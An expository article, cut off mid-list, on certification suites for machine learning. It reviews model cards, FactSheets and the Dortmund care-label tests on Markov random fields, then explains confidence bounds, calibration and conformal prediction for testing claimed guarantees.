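# Certification suites for machine learning: testing whether claimed guarantees hold

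## What does a certification suite do that a model card does not?

A certification suite for machine learning is a program that runs a fixed set of checks on a method or model and summarizes the results, often as a grade. It lets people who did not build a system find out whether the properties its maker claims, such as accuracy, speed or low energy use, actually hold. Without a suite, most buyers have only the maker's description. *The Care Label Concept* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021) describes one such suite, developed mainly at TU Dortmund University in Germany. It produces a one-page "care label", named after the washing instructions sewn into clothes.

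A tester has to distinguish methods, trained models and implementations, which everyday talk about "an AI" lumps together. A *method* is a recipe for learning from data, or for drawing conclusions from what a program has already learned. A *trained model*, or model for short, is the result of running a training recipe on a particular set of data. In practice it is a file of numbers that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". An *implementation* is the code that carries out the recipe on a real machine. *Yes we care!* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, compares implementations to brands of refrigerator. Every brand keeps food cold, but the parts, noise and electricity use differ. Similarly, a neural network may draw several hundred watts on a graphics processor and a tiny fraction of that on a microcontroller.

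A *benchmark* is a shared set of test inputs with known answers, plus a scoring rule. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a common benchmark for image classifiers. The top-ranked label from ResNet-18, a widely used model, is correct for 69.76 percent of ImageNet's test pictures.

### Model cards and FactSheets

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, mostly at Google, was one of two proposals from 2018 that shaped how developers describe their systems. It suggested that every released model come with a one- or two-page document written by the people who build or release the model. The document has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper most emphasizes breaking results down by group, because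 an overall average can hide a bad result for some of the people a system affects.

Their worked example is a card for a smile detector, which they tested on photographs of celebrities. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also lists "fun applications", such as finding smiling photos, as suitable uses and emotion detection as unsuitable, because the people who labelled the training pictures judged how faces looked and not what anyone felt.

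*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM Research, adapts the supplier's declaration of conformity to AI services. Manufacturers in telecommunications and transport often issue these declarations, which are written assurances that a product meets a standard, with the supplier's own tests as evidence. An AI service is something a customer reaches over the internet, and it may chain several models together, such as speech recognition, then translation, then speech synthesis. The paper proposes a FactSheet for the whole service partly because safe components can add up to an unsafe system. The supplier answers questions about purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage, which is the record of the data and versions that went into the service. These questions include which data sets the supplier tested on, how the service should perform on data unlike its training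 data, and whether anyone checked it against adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause errors. Suppliers may add results to a FactSheet later but may not remove any.

Model cards and FactSheets are both self-reported documentation: the maker describes the system, and readers must take the description on trust.

### The case against relying on them

Nobody outside the organization that creates a model card has to check its figures. Mitchell and colleagues conceded from the start that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading results, intended or not. Arnold and colleagues worried that a supplier free to choose the metrics and testing conditions may choose flattering ones. They wanted precise standard definitions so that customers could reproduce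 a result without paying for third-party testing.

It is hard to measure how far reported scores differ from what a user would get, and the best attempt has a flaw. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested the 500 most-downloaded models for sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral) on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Among models whose cards gave a comparable score, about 88 percent did worse when re-run on three standard data sets. Most cards did not name the test data, so the re-run may have used different and harder texts than the developer did, and the paper's conclusion that developers overstate performance is too strong. On 1,000 newly collected Reddit comments, the average score was 0.41, against 0.74 in the cards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of that drop probably comes from the change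 of material, and the human annotators agreed only moderately on the right answers. The study does show that a reader could not predict performance on new text from the card.

Often there is no figure to check, because the developer left the field empty. The largest recent count is in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. Out of 2.9 million public models, the study kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran an open-source extraction tool on each model's page. The tool found training or reference data sets for 39 percent of the models, technical limitations for 17 percent and a safety-risk assessment for 10 percent. It found energy consumption for only 19 models.

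Some of those gaps may come from the tool rather than the cards. Seven fields, including intended use, came out at exactly zero across all 97,940 models, yet the human readers in the sentiment study found some information about direct use in roughly 15 percent of their cards.

Older and smaller counts suggest how much the answer depends on the procedure. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) searched 32,111 cards from October 2022 for keywords belonging to each section. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 cards, chosen to cover different model types and sizes.

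| Count | Cards | Procedure | Cards with evaluation information | Cards with limitations or risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 | keyword search | 15% | 17% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 | four human readers, majority vote | 26% | 4% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 | three levels of completeness | over 90% | no comparable figure |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 | extraction tool | 0% (metric field) | 17% |

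The percentages in the evaluation column range from 0 to more than 90, so no single one is very reliable. The figures for limitations vary less, and in the three larger counts at most about one card in six includes any. Cards for popular models are more complete. Among the 100 most-downloaded models in the 2022 data, 39 percent of cards had a limitations section and 47 percent had an evaluation section.

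*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each company disclosed enough on each of 100 items, and they agreed 89 percent of the time. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

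The average a year earlier was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable. The team had written 55 of the 100 indicators from scratch and left only 9 unchanged. The changes were often meant to make the indicators stricter, and the set of companies had changed too. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

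According to the index, companies usually publish test scores, but often without the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its test data. This matters because a model that has already seen the test questions can score well from memory. The index also measures only disclosure, so a company could earn the point for energy use by reporting a wrong number.

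Even a complete and honest card would not show whether a program has the properties its method should have in theory, and the Dortmund group set out to fill this gap. For example, the junction tree algorithm, a method for computing probabilities in a statistical model, gives exact answers in theory, but its running time can become enormous. Loopy belief propagation, a rival method, needs less computation but often returns probabilities that are too high or too low. A reader who learns that a program uses junction trees therefore knows that its answers should be exact, but no description of the method can establish whether the programmer coded it correctly or how long it takes on the machine at hand.

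As support, Morik and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dacrema and colleagues, in which simple baselines beat methods from leading publications and many published results could not be reproduced. This is good evidence for re-running published experiments, but weaker evidence that implementations break their theoretical guarantees, which is a different kind of failure.

### What a document has that a test does not

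The smile detector's card warns against using it to read emotions. No experiment on the detector would produce that warning, because it could identify smiles perfectly and still be useless for reading emotions, since people also smile when they are unhappy. The warning comes from somebody who knows how the labels were made. The second example card in Mitchell and colleagues, for a program that scores online comments for toxicity, includes a similar statement that the developers did not intend it for fully automated moderation.

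Model cards can also record what nobody has tested. The smile detector's card notes that its test data had no labels for race or skin type, although earlier research had found that face-analysis errors vary with both. A test report covers only the tests somebody ran, so readers have to work out for themselves what is missing.

Some evidence suggests that users want this material. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, which took about 40 minutes per card. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate rise. But downloads are a poor measure of good decisions, and a thorough card is a better sign of a model's popularity than of its quality. In the sentiment study, the share of card fields with full information correlated at 0.62 with a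 model's download rank (1 is a perfect match), but at no more than 0.23 with how well the model performed.

### From a claim to an experiment

One way to improve a self-reported model card is to make its figures verifiable. Hugging Face has a utility that lets a developer send a model to a trusted certifier, who computes certain metrics and signs the result. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) goes further and runs the training or evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the result to the particular model and data. A reader who trusts the chip's manufacturer can be sure that the number came from that computation, and the developer can keep the model and data secret. The reader still has to judge whether the test was the right one to run.

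The builders of a certification suite take a property that a method is claimed to have and design an experiment that could show the claim to be false. The suite runs the experiment on the code and publishes the result in a form that a non-expert can use. For example, if a method's running time should in theory be proportional to the amount of data, the suite can time the code on larger and larger inputs. If the time grows much faster than the data, the claim or the code is wrong. Morik and colleagues say their suite "tests whether stated guarantees hold". They built it for people who want to use a model as they use kitchen equipment, without studying how it works.

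People often use "documentation", "benchmark", "audit" and "certification" loosely, and the words need separating:

- **Documenting** means describing a system. The maker usually does it, and nobody need run anything.
- **Benchmarking** means scoring systems on the same test so that people can compare them. A low score is disappointing, but it contradicts no claim unless somebody made one.
- **Auditing** means that someone investigates a system, its records or the organisation behind it, and reports what they find. Mitchell and colleagues recommend audits by third parties as a complement to model cards.
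- **Certifying** means checking a system against requirements fixed beforehand and vouching for the outcome, typically with a mark or certificate.

Who can certify a model is disputed. Arnold and colleagues reserve the word "certification" for mandatory schemes in which third parties conduct the tests. Requiring the scheme to be mandatory seems too strict, since their own survey of other industries includes a voluntary certificate for data archives. Third-party testing matters more. A developer who runs a suite on their own model has produced a supplier's declaration backed by better tests. If an independent laboratory runs the same suite, the result is much closer to what most people mean by a certificate.

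The Dortmund group uses the word more freely, as its comparison with earlier work shows. Alongside model cards and FactSheets, the group considers two proposals about the resources that computing uses. In 2019, Schwartz and colleagues urged researchers to publish a "price tag" for training with their results, and in 2020 Henderson and colleagues released a framework for measuring energy use.

| | FactSheets | Model cards | Schwartz | Henderson | Care labels |
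|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a trained model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Test compliance with theory | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Consider different hardware | no | no | proposed only | yes | yes |
| Comprehensible for non-experts | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Morik and colleagues drew up this comparison and chose rows on which care labels do well. The first row credits FactSheets with certifying models, although the FactSheets paper distinguishes its declarations from certification. There is no row for intended use, where model cards and FactSheets would have done better. Morik and colleagues left it out because they hold that a method's properties should be classified independently of any particular use.

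The second row sets care labels apart, but it applies only where theory supplies a usable guarantee, as it does for junction trees. For neural networks, Morik and colleagues found that general theoretical bounds do not differ between types of network, so they had no basis for rating each type separately. Instead, they label particular trained networks on particular data sets, using ratings drawn from published figures and new measurements. They describe this approach as very close to FactSheets and model cards, except that they present the properties differently and verify them.

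## How does a suite turn a method's theory into tests?

The Dortmund group found little usable theory for neural networks but a good deal for Markov random fields, an older family of statistical models. Their checks for these models show how to turn a theorem into an experiment, and what can go wrong in doing so.

### Markov random fields

A Markov random field uses a graph to describe how many uncertain quantities depend on each other. Each vertex stands for one quantity, and an edge joins any two that influence each other directly. In a black-and-white photograph, for instance, each pixel could be a vertex with edges to the pixels beside, above and below it, because neighbouring pixels tend to match.

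The model gives a probability to every possible picture. It builds this up from *cliques*, which are groups of vertices that all have edges to one another. (On a grid, the only cliques that matter are pairs of neighbours.) Each clique $C$ has a function $\psi_C$ that scores the values inside it. The probability of a whole picture $x$ is the product of these scores, divided by a constant:

$$P(X=x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{C}\psi_C(x_C)$$

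The constant $Z$ is the sum of that product over every possible picture, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The scores depend on weights, which training adjusts to fit the data.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, each black or white, and scores 3 if they match and 1 if they differ. The four possible pictures score 3, 3, 1 and 1, so $Z$ is 8 and the probability that both pixels are black is 3/8. The probability that the left pixel is black, whatever the right one is, is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. This is a *marginal* probability, and computing marginals is one of the main uses of these models.

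The sum is easy with two pixels, but a 14×14 grid has 196 pixels and about 10^59 possible pictures, too many for any computer to add up one at a time. The junction tree algorithm gets the exact answer with far less work. It groups the pixels into overlapping clusters, arranges the clusters in a tree and passes partial sums along the branches to avoid repeating additions. However, it has to store a table with an entry for every combination of values in a cluster. On a square grid, even the best arrangement needs a cluster with one more pixel than the grid has along its side, so a 14×14 grid needs tables of up to 2^15, or 32,768, entries, and a 15×15 grid needs twice that.

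Loopy belief propagation avoids the big tables. The program keeps an estimate for each vertex and repeatedly updates it with information from the vertex's neighbours until the estimates stop changing. A 14×14 grid has 364 edges, so one round takes only 728 small updates, one in each direction along each edge. The result is exact on a graph without loops, but on a grid, information can travel round a loop back to where it started, and the program then counts it again as if it were new. As a result, the estimates may be wrong or may never stop changing.

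### From the expert database to a test

The suite that Morik and colleagues described in 2021 has three inputs: an expert database, an implementation, and data to test it on.

Experts fill the database with criteria, which are true-or-false statements about a method or one of its components. A user who sets up a Markov random field chooses a loss function, an optimizer and an inference algorithm, and each choice brings its own criteria. The junction tree algorithm is exact and always gives the same output for the same input, but its time and memory grow exponentially with *tree width*, the size of the largest cluster minus one. Belief propagation is not guaranteed to be exact. Its resource use grows at most quadratically with the number of edges or the number of states a vertex can take, and the user has to decide when to stop the updates.

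The suite assigns letter grades to a method's *static properties* without running it, by combining the criteria stored in the database for the chosen components. It tests *dynamic properties* by running one implementation on one machine. Moving the same program from a CPU to a GPU can therefore change the lower half of the care label, which shows the dynamic properties, but not the upper half, which shows the static ones.

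Some criteria connect the two levels by triggering a test. For example, if the database lists an algorithm as exact, the suite compares the program's answers with the true ones. Such tests, called *bound checks*, examine whether an implementation stays within its theoretical limit.

The suite tested *pxpy* (Piatkowski, 2021), a Python library that contains both the junction tree algorithm and belief propagation. Nico Piatkowski, who holds its copyright, also co-authored both care label papers. The test data were synthetic grids with two possible states per vertex.

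### Does the program return the right probabilities?

Real data would be no use for checking exactness, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind them. With synthetic data the tester picks the weights and so knows the distribution. The check then runs as follows:

1. Compute the true marginals for the chosen weights, using the junction tree algorithm.
2. Give the same weights to the program under test and collect its marginals.
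3. At each vertex, measure how far the two answers differ.
4. Take the largest difference on the grid. The program passes if this is below a threshold.

The measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the true distribution at a vertex and $q$ the computed one, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible values. It is zero when the answers agree and grows as they move apart. Using the largest value makes the check strict in one respect, since a single bad vertex among 196 is enough to fail a program.

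The junction tree algorithm passed, while belief propagation passed on some data sets but failed on most, so Morik and colleagues gave it no check mark. This is roughly what theory predicts. The failures do not count against Piatkowski's code, because belief propagation is not guaranteed to be exact on a grid. The check cannot distinguish a correct implementation of belief propagation from a faulty one, since both give wrong answers. Graphs without loops would have made a better test, because a correct implementation has to match the true marginals on them.

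How strict the junction tree's test is depends partly on the threshold, which the 2021 paper prints as "10e-3" without giving a reason for the choice. In programming notation that means 0.01, but many readers will take it for 10^-3, or 0.001. At 0.01, a program could report a 57 percent chance when the true chance is 50 percent and still pass, whereas at 0.001 it could be off by only about two percentage points. Rare events are a bigger worry. If the true chance of a value is one in a thousand and the program reports one in a million, the divergence is about 0.006, which also passes at 0.01. That error would matter a great deal to someone using the model to estimate the chance of a rare fault. In the 2022 paper, Morik and colleagues do not state the threshold.

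The two papers also differ in what they compare. The 2021 check compares one vertex at a time, so it can miss serious faults. Suppose a faulty program ignores the edge in the two-pixel picture and treats the pixels as independent. It still gives the correct marginal of 1/2 for each pixel, so it passes with a divergence of zero. But it gives 1/4 as the chance that both are black, when the right answer is 3/8. The 2022 check compares whole cliques and would give a divergence of about 0.13 here. This is an improvement because people use these models largely to find out how quantities depend on each other.

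The more serious problem is that step 1 computes the true marginals with the junction tree algorithm, which is also one of the two algorithms under test. Neither paper names a second library for computing these reference answers. If they also came from pxpy, which seems likely, the junction tree passed a comparison with itself, and any fault in its code would have affected both results equally and gone undetected.

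Even the comparison with belief propagation may not be fully independent, because the two algorithms share a library, and a fault in shared code can corrupt both answers in the same way. The pxpy changelog records fixes to "multi-core normalization" and to a "subtle bug in parameter initialization". The library also uses 32-bit arithmetic by default, which keeps about seven significant digits, so the reference answers may carry the same rounding errors as the answers under test. Pxpy's junction tree may still be correct, but the experiment gives little evidence that it is.

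Checking the code against exact answers on small grids would catch many mistakes that a self-comparison cannot, though it would not prove that the code is right on large grids. A 4×4 grid has only 65,536 possible pictures, and a few lines of separate code can add up their probabilities in moments. Even a 5×5 grid, with about 34 million pictures, is manageable. Another option is to compare pxpy with a library that other people wrote.

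### Does training reach the best weights?

A separate check in the 2022 paper tests training. Training a Markov random field usually means finding the weights that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the training data. For the models in these experiments, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum. An optimizer that keeps increasing the log-likelihood should therefore get arbitrarily close to the maximum, where the slope is zero.

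For each clique and each combination of values, the slope, or gradient, is the share of training examples that contain the combination minus the probability the model gives it. If 40 percent of the training pictures have a certain pair of pixels both black and the model gives this a probability of 35 percent, that part of the gradient is 0.05, and the optimizer should raise the corresponding weight. The suite trains the model, then computes the length of the whole gradient vector. The check succeeds if this length is close enough to zero, but Morik and colleagues do not say how close it must be.

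This test has the same weakness as the previous one, because the model's probabilities in the gradient must come from an inference algorithm. If that algorithm is belief propagation, training can stop where its wrong estimates match the data, so that the computed gradient is zero but the true gradient is not. A pass would show that the optimizer had converged, but the weights might still be some way from the best ones. At least on small grids, recomputing the final gradient with an exact, independent program would show whether the true gradient is zero.

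### Does the cost grow as theory says?

In measurements that Morik and colleagues published in 2022, the junction tree took 9.86 seconds and 416.88 watt-seconds of energy on a 14×14 grid, while belief propagation took 599.84 microseconds and 20.63 milliwatt-seconds. The exact answer therefore took about 16,000 times as long and used about 20,000 times as much energy. Fischer, a member of the group, reproduces a care label for belief propagation from the same paper in the 2025 dissertation *Advancing the Sustainability of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, but that label lists 944.11 microseconds and 44.76 milliwatt-seconds for a grid of this size. Perhaps the figures come from different runs or machines. The discrepancy is large when comparing two implementations of belief propagation, but trivial compared with the gap between the two algorithms.

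Measurements at one size cannot show how cost grows, so the suite also has a complexity check. In the 2021 experiment, Morik and colleagues ran both algorithms on grids from 2×2 to 15×15, which is 4 to 225 vertices, and recorded time and memory. The suite then fits several curves to the measurements:

- linear: $ax+b$
- quadratic: $ax^2+bx+c$
- exponential: $a\,e^{bx}+c$

For each curve, the software finds the coefficients that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty on the coefficients. It takes the curve with the smallest total as the program's growth class, and the suite compares this with the class in the expert database. Both algorithms passed for both time and memory. The 2022 version fits linear, quadratic and cubic curves to some of the measurements and scores them on the rest (cross-validation).

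The junction tree could hardly have failed the 2021 check. Its theoretical limit is exponential, the fastest-growing curve on the list, so no result could have put the program over the limit. A program that computed $Z$ by going through every possible picture would also show exponential growth, so it would pass on any grids small enough for it to finish. Pxpy handled a 14×14 grid in ten seconds, which is better evidence because it rules out a program that visits 10^59 pictures.

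It is also unclear what "exponential" refers to, because the formula uses $x$ for "some scaling input", which could be the side of the grid or the number of vertices. The junction tree's cost roughly doubles each time the side grows by one, so it is close to exponential in the side. But a grid with side $k$ has $k^2$ vertices, so with $n$ vertices the cost is roughly proportional to $n \times 2^{\sqrt{n}}$. This eventually outgrows every polynomial but grows more slowly than any true exponential in $n$, and none of the curves on the list has that shape.

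The fit can't reveal the mismatch because 225 vertices are too few. The next table compares the idealized amount of computation for the junction tree with two curves from quite different growth classes. Each column gives percentages of its value at 15×15.

| Grid | Vertices ($n$) | Junction tree, $n \times 2^{\sqrt{n}}$ | Sixth power, $n^6$ | Exponential, $e^{0.0287n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 225 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
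| 14×14 | 196 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 43.5 |
| 13×13 | 169 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| 12×12 | 144 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 10×10 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 5×5 | 25 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.3 |

On grids from 2×2 to 15×15, the sixth power and the exponential both stay within two percentage points of the junction tree's curve. Ordinary variation in running times could hide differences that small. Using squared errors makes the curves even harder to tell apart, because the two or three largest grids account for nearly all of the total. The curves are proportionally far apart on small grids, but there a program spends much of its time on startup, which is unrelated to the algorithm.

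Predicting the computation needed for larger grids would distinguish the candidate curves better. Suppose a tester fits each type of curve to the 11×11 and 12×12 grids and uses it to predict the computation at 15×15. A power of $n$ predicts about 9 times the amount at 12×12, and an exponential in $n$ predicts about 21 times. The junction tree's idealized computation at 15×15 is 12.5 times the amount at 12×12, so both predictions would be far off. Cross-validation would reveal these errors only if the tester held out the largest grids, because holding out sizes from the middle of the range mostly tests how well a curve interpolates.

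The check is stricter for belief propagation, because its limit is quadratic and a program that turned out to be exponential would fail. The check would probably catch a mistake that made the running time explode on larger grids. It might miss a subtler slowdown, since the whole calculation on a 14×14 grid takes less than a millisecond, and fixed overhead can hide any growth in so short a time. This is clear in the 2021 measurements, where belief propagation was slower on the graphics processor than on the ordinary one. Morik and colleagues attributed the difference to the time spent copying data in memory and expected the disadvantage to vanish on larger inputs. If so, the grids were too small to show how the graphics processor version behaves at scale, although it too received its check marks.

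### Who builds the checks?

Morik and colleagues end the 2022 paper with the worry that people have to build the expert database and the checks by hand. Markov random fields are a favourable case, because they have decades of theory behind them and the team included an author of the library. The group still needed criteria for every component and specially designed tests for exactness, training and resource use. The library also offers a third inference algorithm, which uses random numbers, and two methods that draw random samples from the model. Their answers can change from run to run, so they would need different tests.

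Hand-written entries can also be wrong or incomplete, and then the suite tests for the wrong thing. For example, the quadratic limit for belief propagation makes sense for a single round of updates, but the total running time also depends on the number of rounds. On a graph with loops the updates may never settle, so in practice the user's stopping rule limits the number of rounds. A program could therefore stay within the quadratic limit in every round and still run far longer than a reader of the label would expect.

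By 2025 the group had largely given up on this part of the project. Fischer writes that applying the original concept to a wide range of methods "explodes in complexity", and thinks that writing all the criteria and tests would probably take the whole research community. Fischer also argues that comparing theoretical properties matters less now that the best public models are all deep neural networks. The group's later labels leave theory out and report measured qualities such as accuracy, running time and energy use.

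Morik and colleagues promised in 2022 to publish the suite, but it does not seem to have appeared, and Fischer's history of the labels mentions no release. Without its code, outsiders cannot look up the missing thresholds or find out which program computed the "true" marginals. *Towards More Sustainable and Trustworthy Reporting in Machine Learning* (Fischer, Liebig and Morik, 2024) introduced a successor called STREP, short for "sustainable and trustworthy reporting", which is public. It turns tables of measured results into comparisons, ratings and labels, but does not check bounds.

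## Which properties can be tested, and how many runs does it take?

How much an experiment can settle depends on the kind of claim. For example, the timing checks on Markov random fields stopped at 225 vertices, although the theory covers grids of every size. An *average-case claim* is about how often something happens on inputs drawn from a stated source. A *worst-case claim* is that something never happens on any input in a stated set. Other claims are about ever larger inputs (asymptotic claims), the training procedure or future conditions.

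| Kind of claim | Example | What an experiment can do |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | The classifier mislabels under 2 percent of the photographs that customers upload | Estimate the rate, with a confidence bound |
| Worst-case | No change of under 1 percent in the brightness of the pixels alters this photograph's label | Refute it with one counterexample, but never confirm it by sampling |
| Asymptotic | Running time grows in proportion to the number of records | Check the sizes tried |
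| Training procedure | Retraining from a new random start almost always gives a model that is at least 90 percent accurate | Estimate how often, by training many times |
| Future conditions | The model will be as accurate next year as it is now | Nothing until next year |

Confirming the worst-case claim that no allowed change to the photograph alters its label takes either a proof or a set of inputs small enough to test in full. A million random changes that leave the label the same are not enough, because an attacker will search for one that alters it.

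Timings cannot strictly refute an asymptotic claim, because it only concerns what happens beyond some unspecified size. The claim becomes testable once it includes specific limits, such as "at most two milliseconds per record, up to a million records".

Claims about training take a lot of computation to test because a trained model, however often a suite runs it, is the result of a single training run. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one training run in 20 goes wrong, a tester needs 59 successful runs in a row. That is easy for a classifier that trains in a minute but impractical for a model that takes weeks. Privacy guarantees are also claims about training, and testers check them with specially designed audits.

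### The arithmetic of clean runs

If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, a tester who runs it on $n$ inputs picked independently at random has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of seeing no failures. A system that fails on 1 percent of inputs will show no failures in 100 runs 37 percent of the time, so 100 runs without a failure are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

A *confidence bound* is a limit computed from test results by a procedure that errs no more often than a chosen rate. To get the 95 percent upper bound after a clean test, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5 percent chance:

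$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A hundred clean runs give a bound of about 3 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 46,000 at 99 percent confidence.

The 95 percent describes the test procedure, not the particular system. If 1,000 makers each submitted a system that failed slightly more often than the limit, about 50 of the systems would pass, all of them wrongly. Working out how likely it is that a passing system meets the limit also requires knowing how common bad systems are among those submitted.

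### When some runs fail

A tester who sees a few failures can still compute a bound, using a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If $x$ of the $n$ runs failed, the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}=0.05$$

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing $x$ failures or fewer. With $x=0$ the equation is the one for clean runs.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests rules for when a language model should decline to answer. One rule failed once in 28 runs, an observed rate of 3.6 percent. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of at most one failure is $(1-p)^{28}+28p(1-p)^{27}$. This chance is 22 percent when $p$ is 10 percent and falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 16 percent, so the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 16 percent. The limit for this kind of error was 15 percent, so the rule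 narrowly missed certification. A rule for another model had two failures in 41 runs, a higher observed rate, but it passed because the larger sample brought the bound just under 15 percent.

The Clopper-Pearson *interval* adds a lower bound and splits the 5 percent chance of error between the two ends. After $n$ clean runs, its upper end is about $3.7/n$, compared with $3/n$ for the one-sided bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the interval, so anyone comparing two certificates needs to know which version each tester used.

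A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. The next table shows how many runs are needed to allow some failures when the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The last column is for a system whose true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the good system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
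| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting, because beginning with the first row and moving down one after each failure gives bad systems several chances to pass.

Picking the best of several candidates causes the same problem. If a developer tests 20 versions of a prompt, all with failure rates at the limit, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) therefore divides the permitted error rate by the number of prompts. With 20 prompts, 5 percent becomes 0.25 percent for each, and the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ clean runs becomes $6/n$. The developer needs twice as many runs per prompt, which seems reasonable.

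Many published evaluations use a simpler interval based on the bell curve. After ten runs without a failure, the usual textbook formula gives an upper limit of exactly zero on the failure rate, even though ten runs can't rule out failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals fail badly on small data sets and that Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than they need to be. It recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. That is sensible advice for comparing models, but a certificate is valued for an error rate that never exceeds the stated one, and these alternatives only achieve that approximately.

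### What has to be true of the runs

All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use.

Suppose a tester gets 30,000 runs by rewording 300 questions in 100 ways each. If a model that fails a question tends to fail every rewording of it, the test provides little more information than 300 runs would, and a valid bound on the failure rate is close to 1 percent instead of 1 in 10,000. Counting questions instead of runs corrects for this. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) takes this approach in medicine. Its error guarantee assumes that patients are independent of each other, which is easier to defend than assuming that several decisions about the same patient are independent.

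A mismatch between test inputs and real inputs can do more damage. Suppose a system fails on one in ten handwritten forms and never on printed ones. If one test input in 10,000 is handwritten, the failure rate in testing is 1 in 100,000, and the system has a 74 percent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If the office that buys the system receives one handwritten form in every 100, the system will fail there on about one form in 1,000.

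Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. A crude conversion is possible if the tester knows a number $c$ such that no input is more than $c$ times as common in use as in testing. The failure rate in use is then at most $c$ times the rate in testing. For the forms, $c$ is 100, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 in testing becomes 1 in 100 at the office. But buyers rarely know $c$, and it is infinite if the test left out an input that occurs in use.

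The test also has to detect failures. If an automatic grader misses half of them, $3/n$ bounds only the rate of failures it detects, and the bound on the rate of all failures is $6/n$.

### Calibration

Many systems attach a probability to each answer. Such a system is *calibrated* if events it gives an 80 percent chance happen 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A hospital that orders more tests whenever a patient's predicted risk exceeds 10 percent depends on calibration.

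To check calibration at 80 percent, collect the predictions the model made with 80 percent confidence and count how many came true. Suppose 73 out of 100 did. The 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 63 to 81 percent, which includes 80, so the model may well be calibrated. If 730 out of 1,000 came true, the interval runs from 70 to 76 percent, and the model is overconfident. Checking the whole range of confidence levels takes several times as many predictions.

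Few predictions are exactly 80 percent, so testers usually group those between, say, 75 and 85 percent. Errors can cancel within a group. If the predictions of 76 percent come true 84 percent of the time and those of 84 percent come true 76 percent of the time, the group looks perfectly calibrated.

A common summary, the *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between the predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by the size of each group. Chance alone keeps it above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model, which shows a typical gap of about three percentage points in a group of 100 predictions at 80 percent. A suite that grades models on this score therefore needs either large groups or an allowance for chance.

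Calibration is also easy to achieve when it is the only requirement. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### The coverage promise of conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way of turning any model's output into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed hit rate. Instead of "cat", the program might return "cat or fox", with the promise that its sets contain the right answer at least 90 percent of the time. The usual recipe for a classifier is short:

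1. Set aside 999 labelled pictures that the model did not train on.
2. Score each one by how surprised the model was, which is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new picture, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

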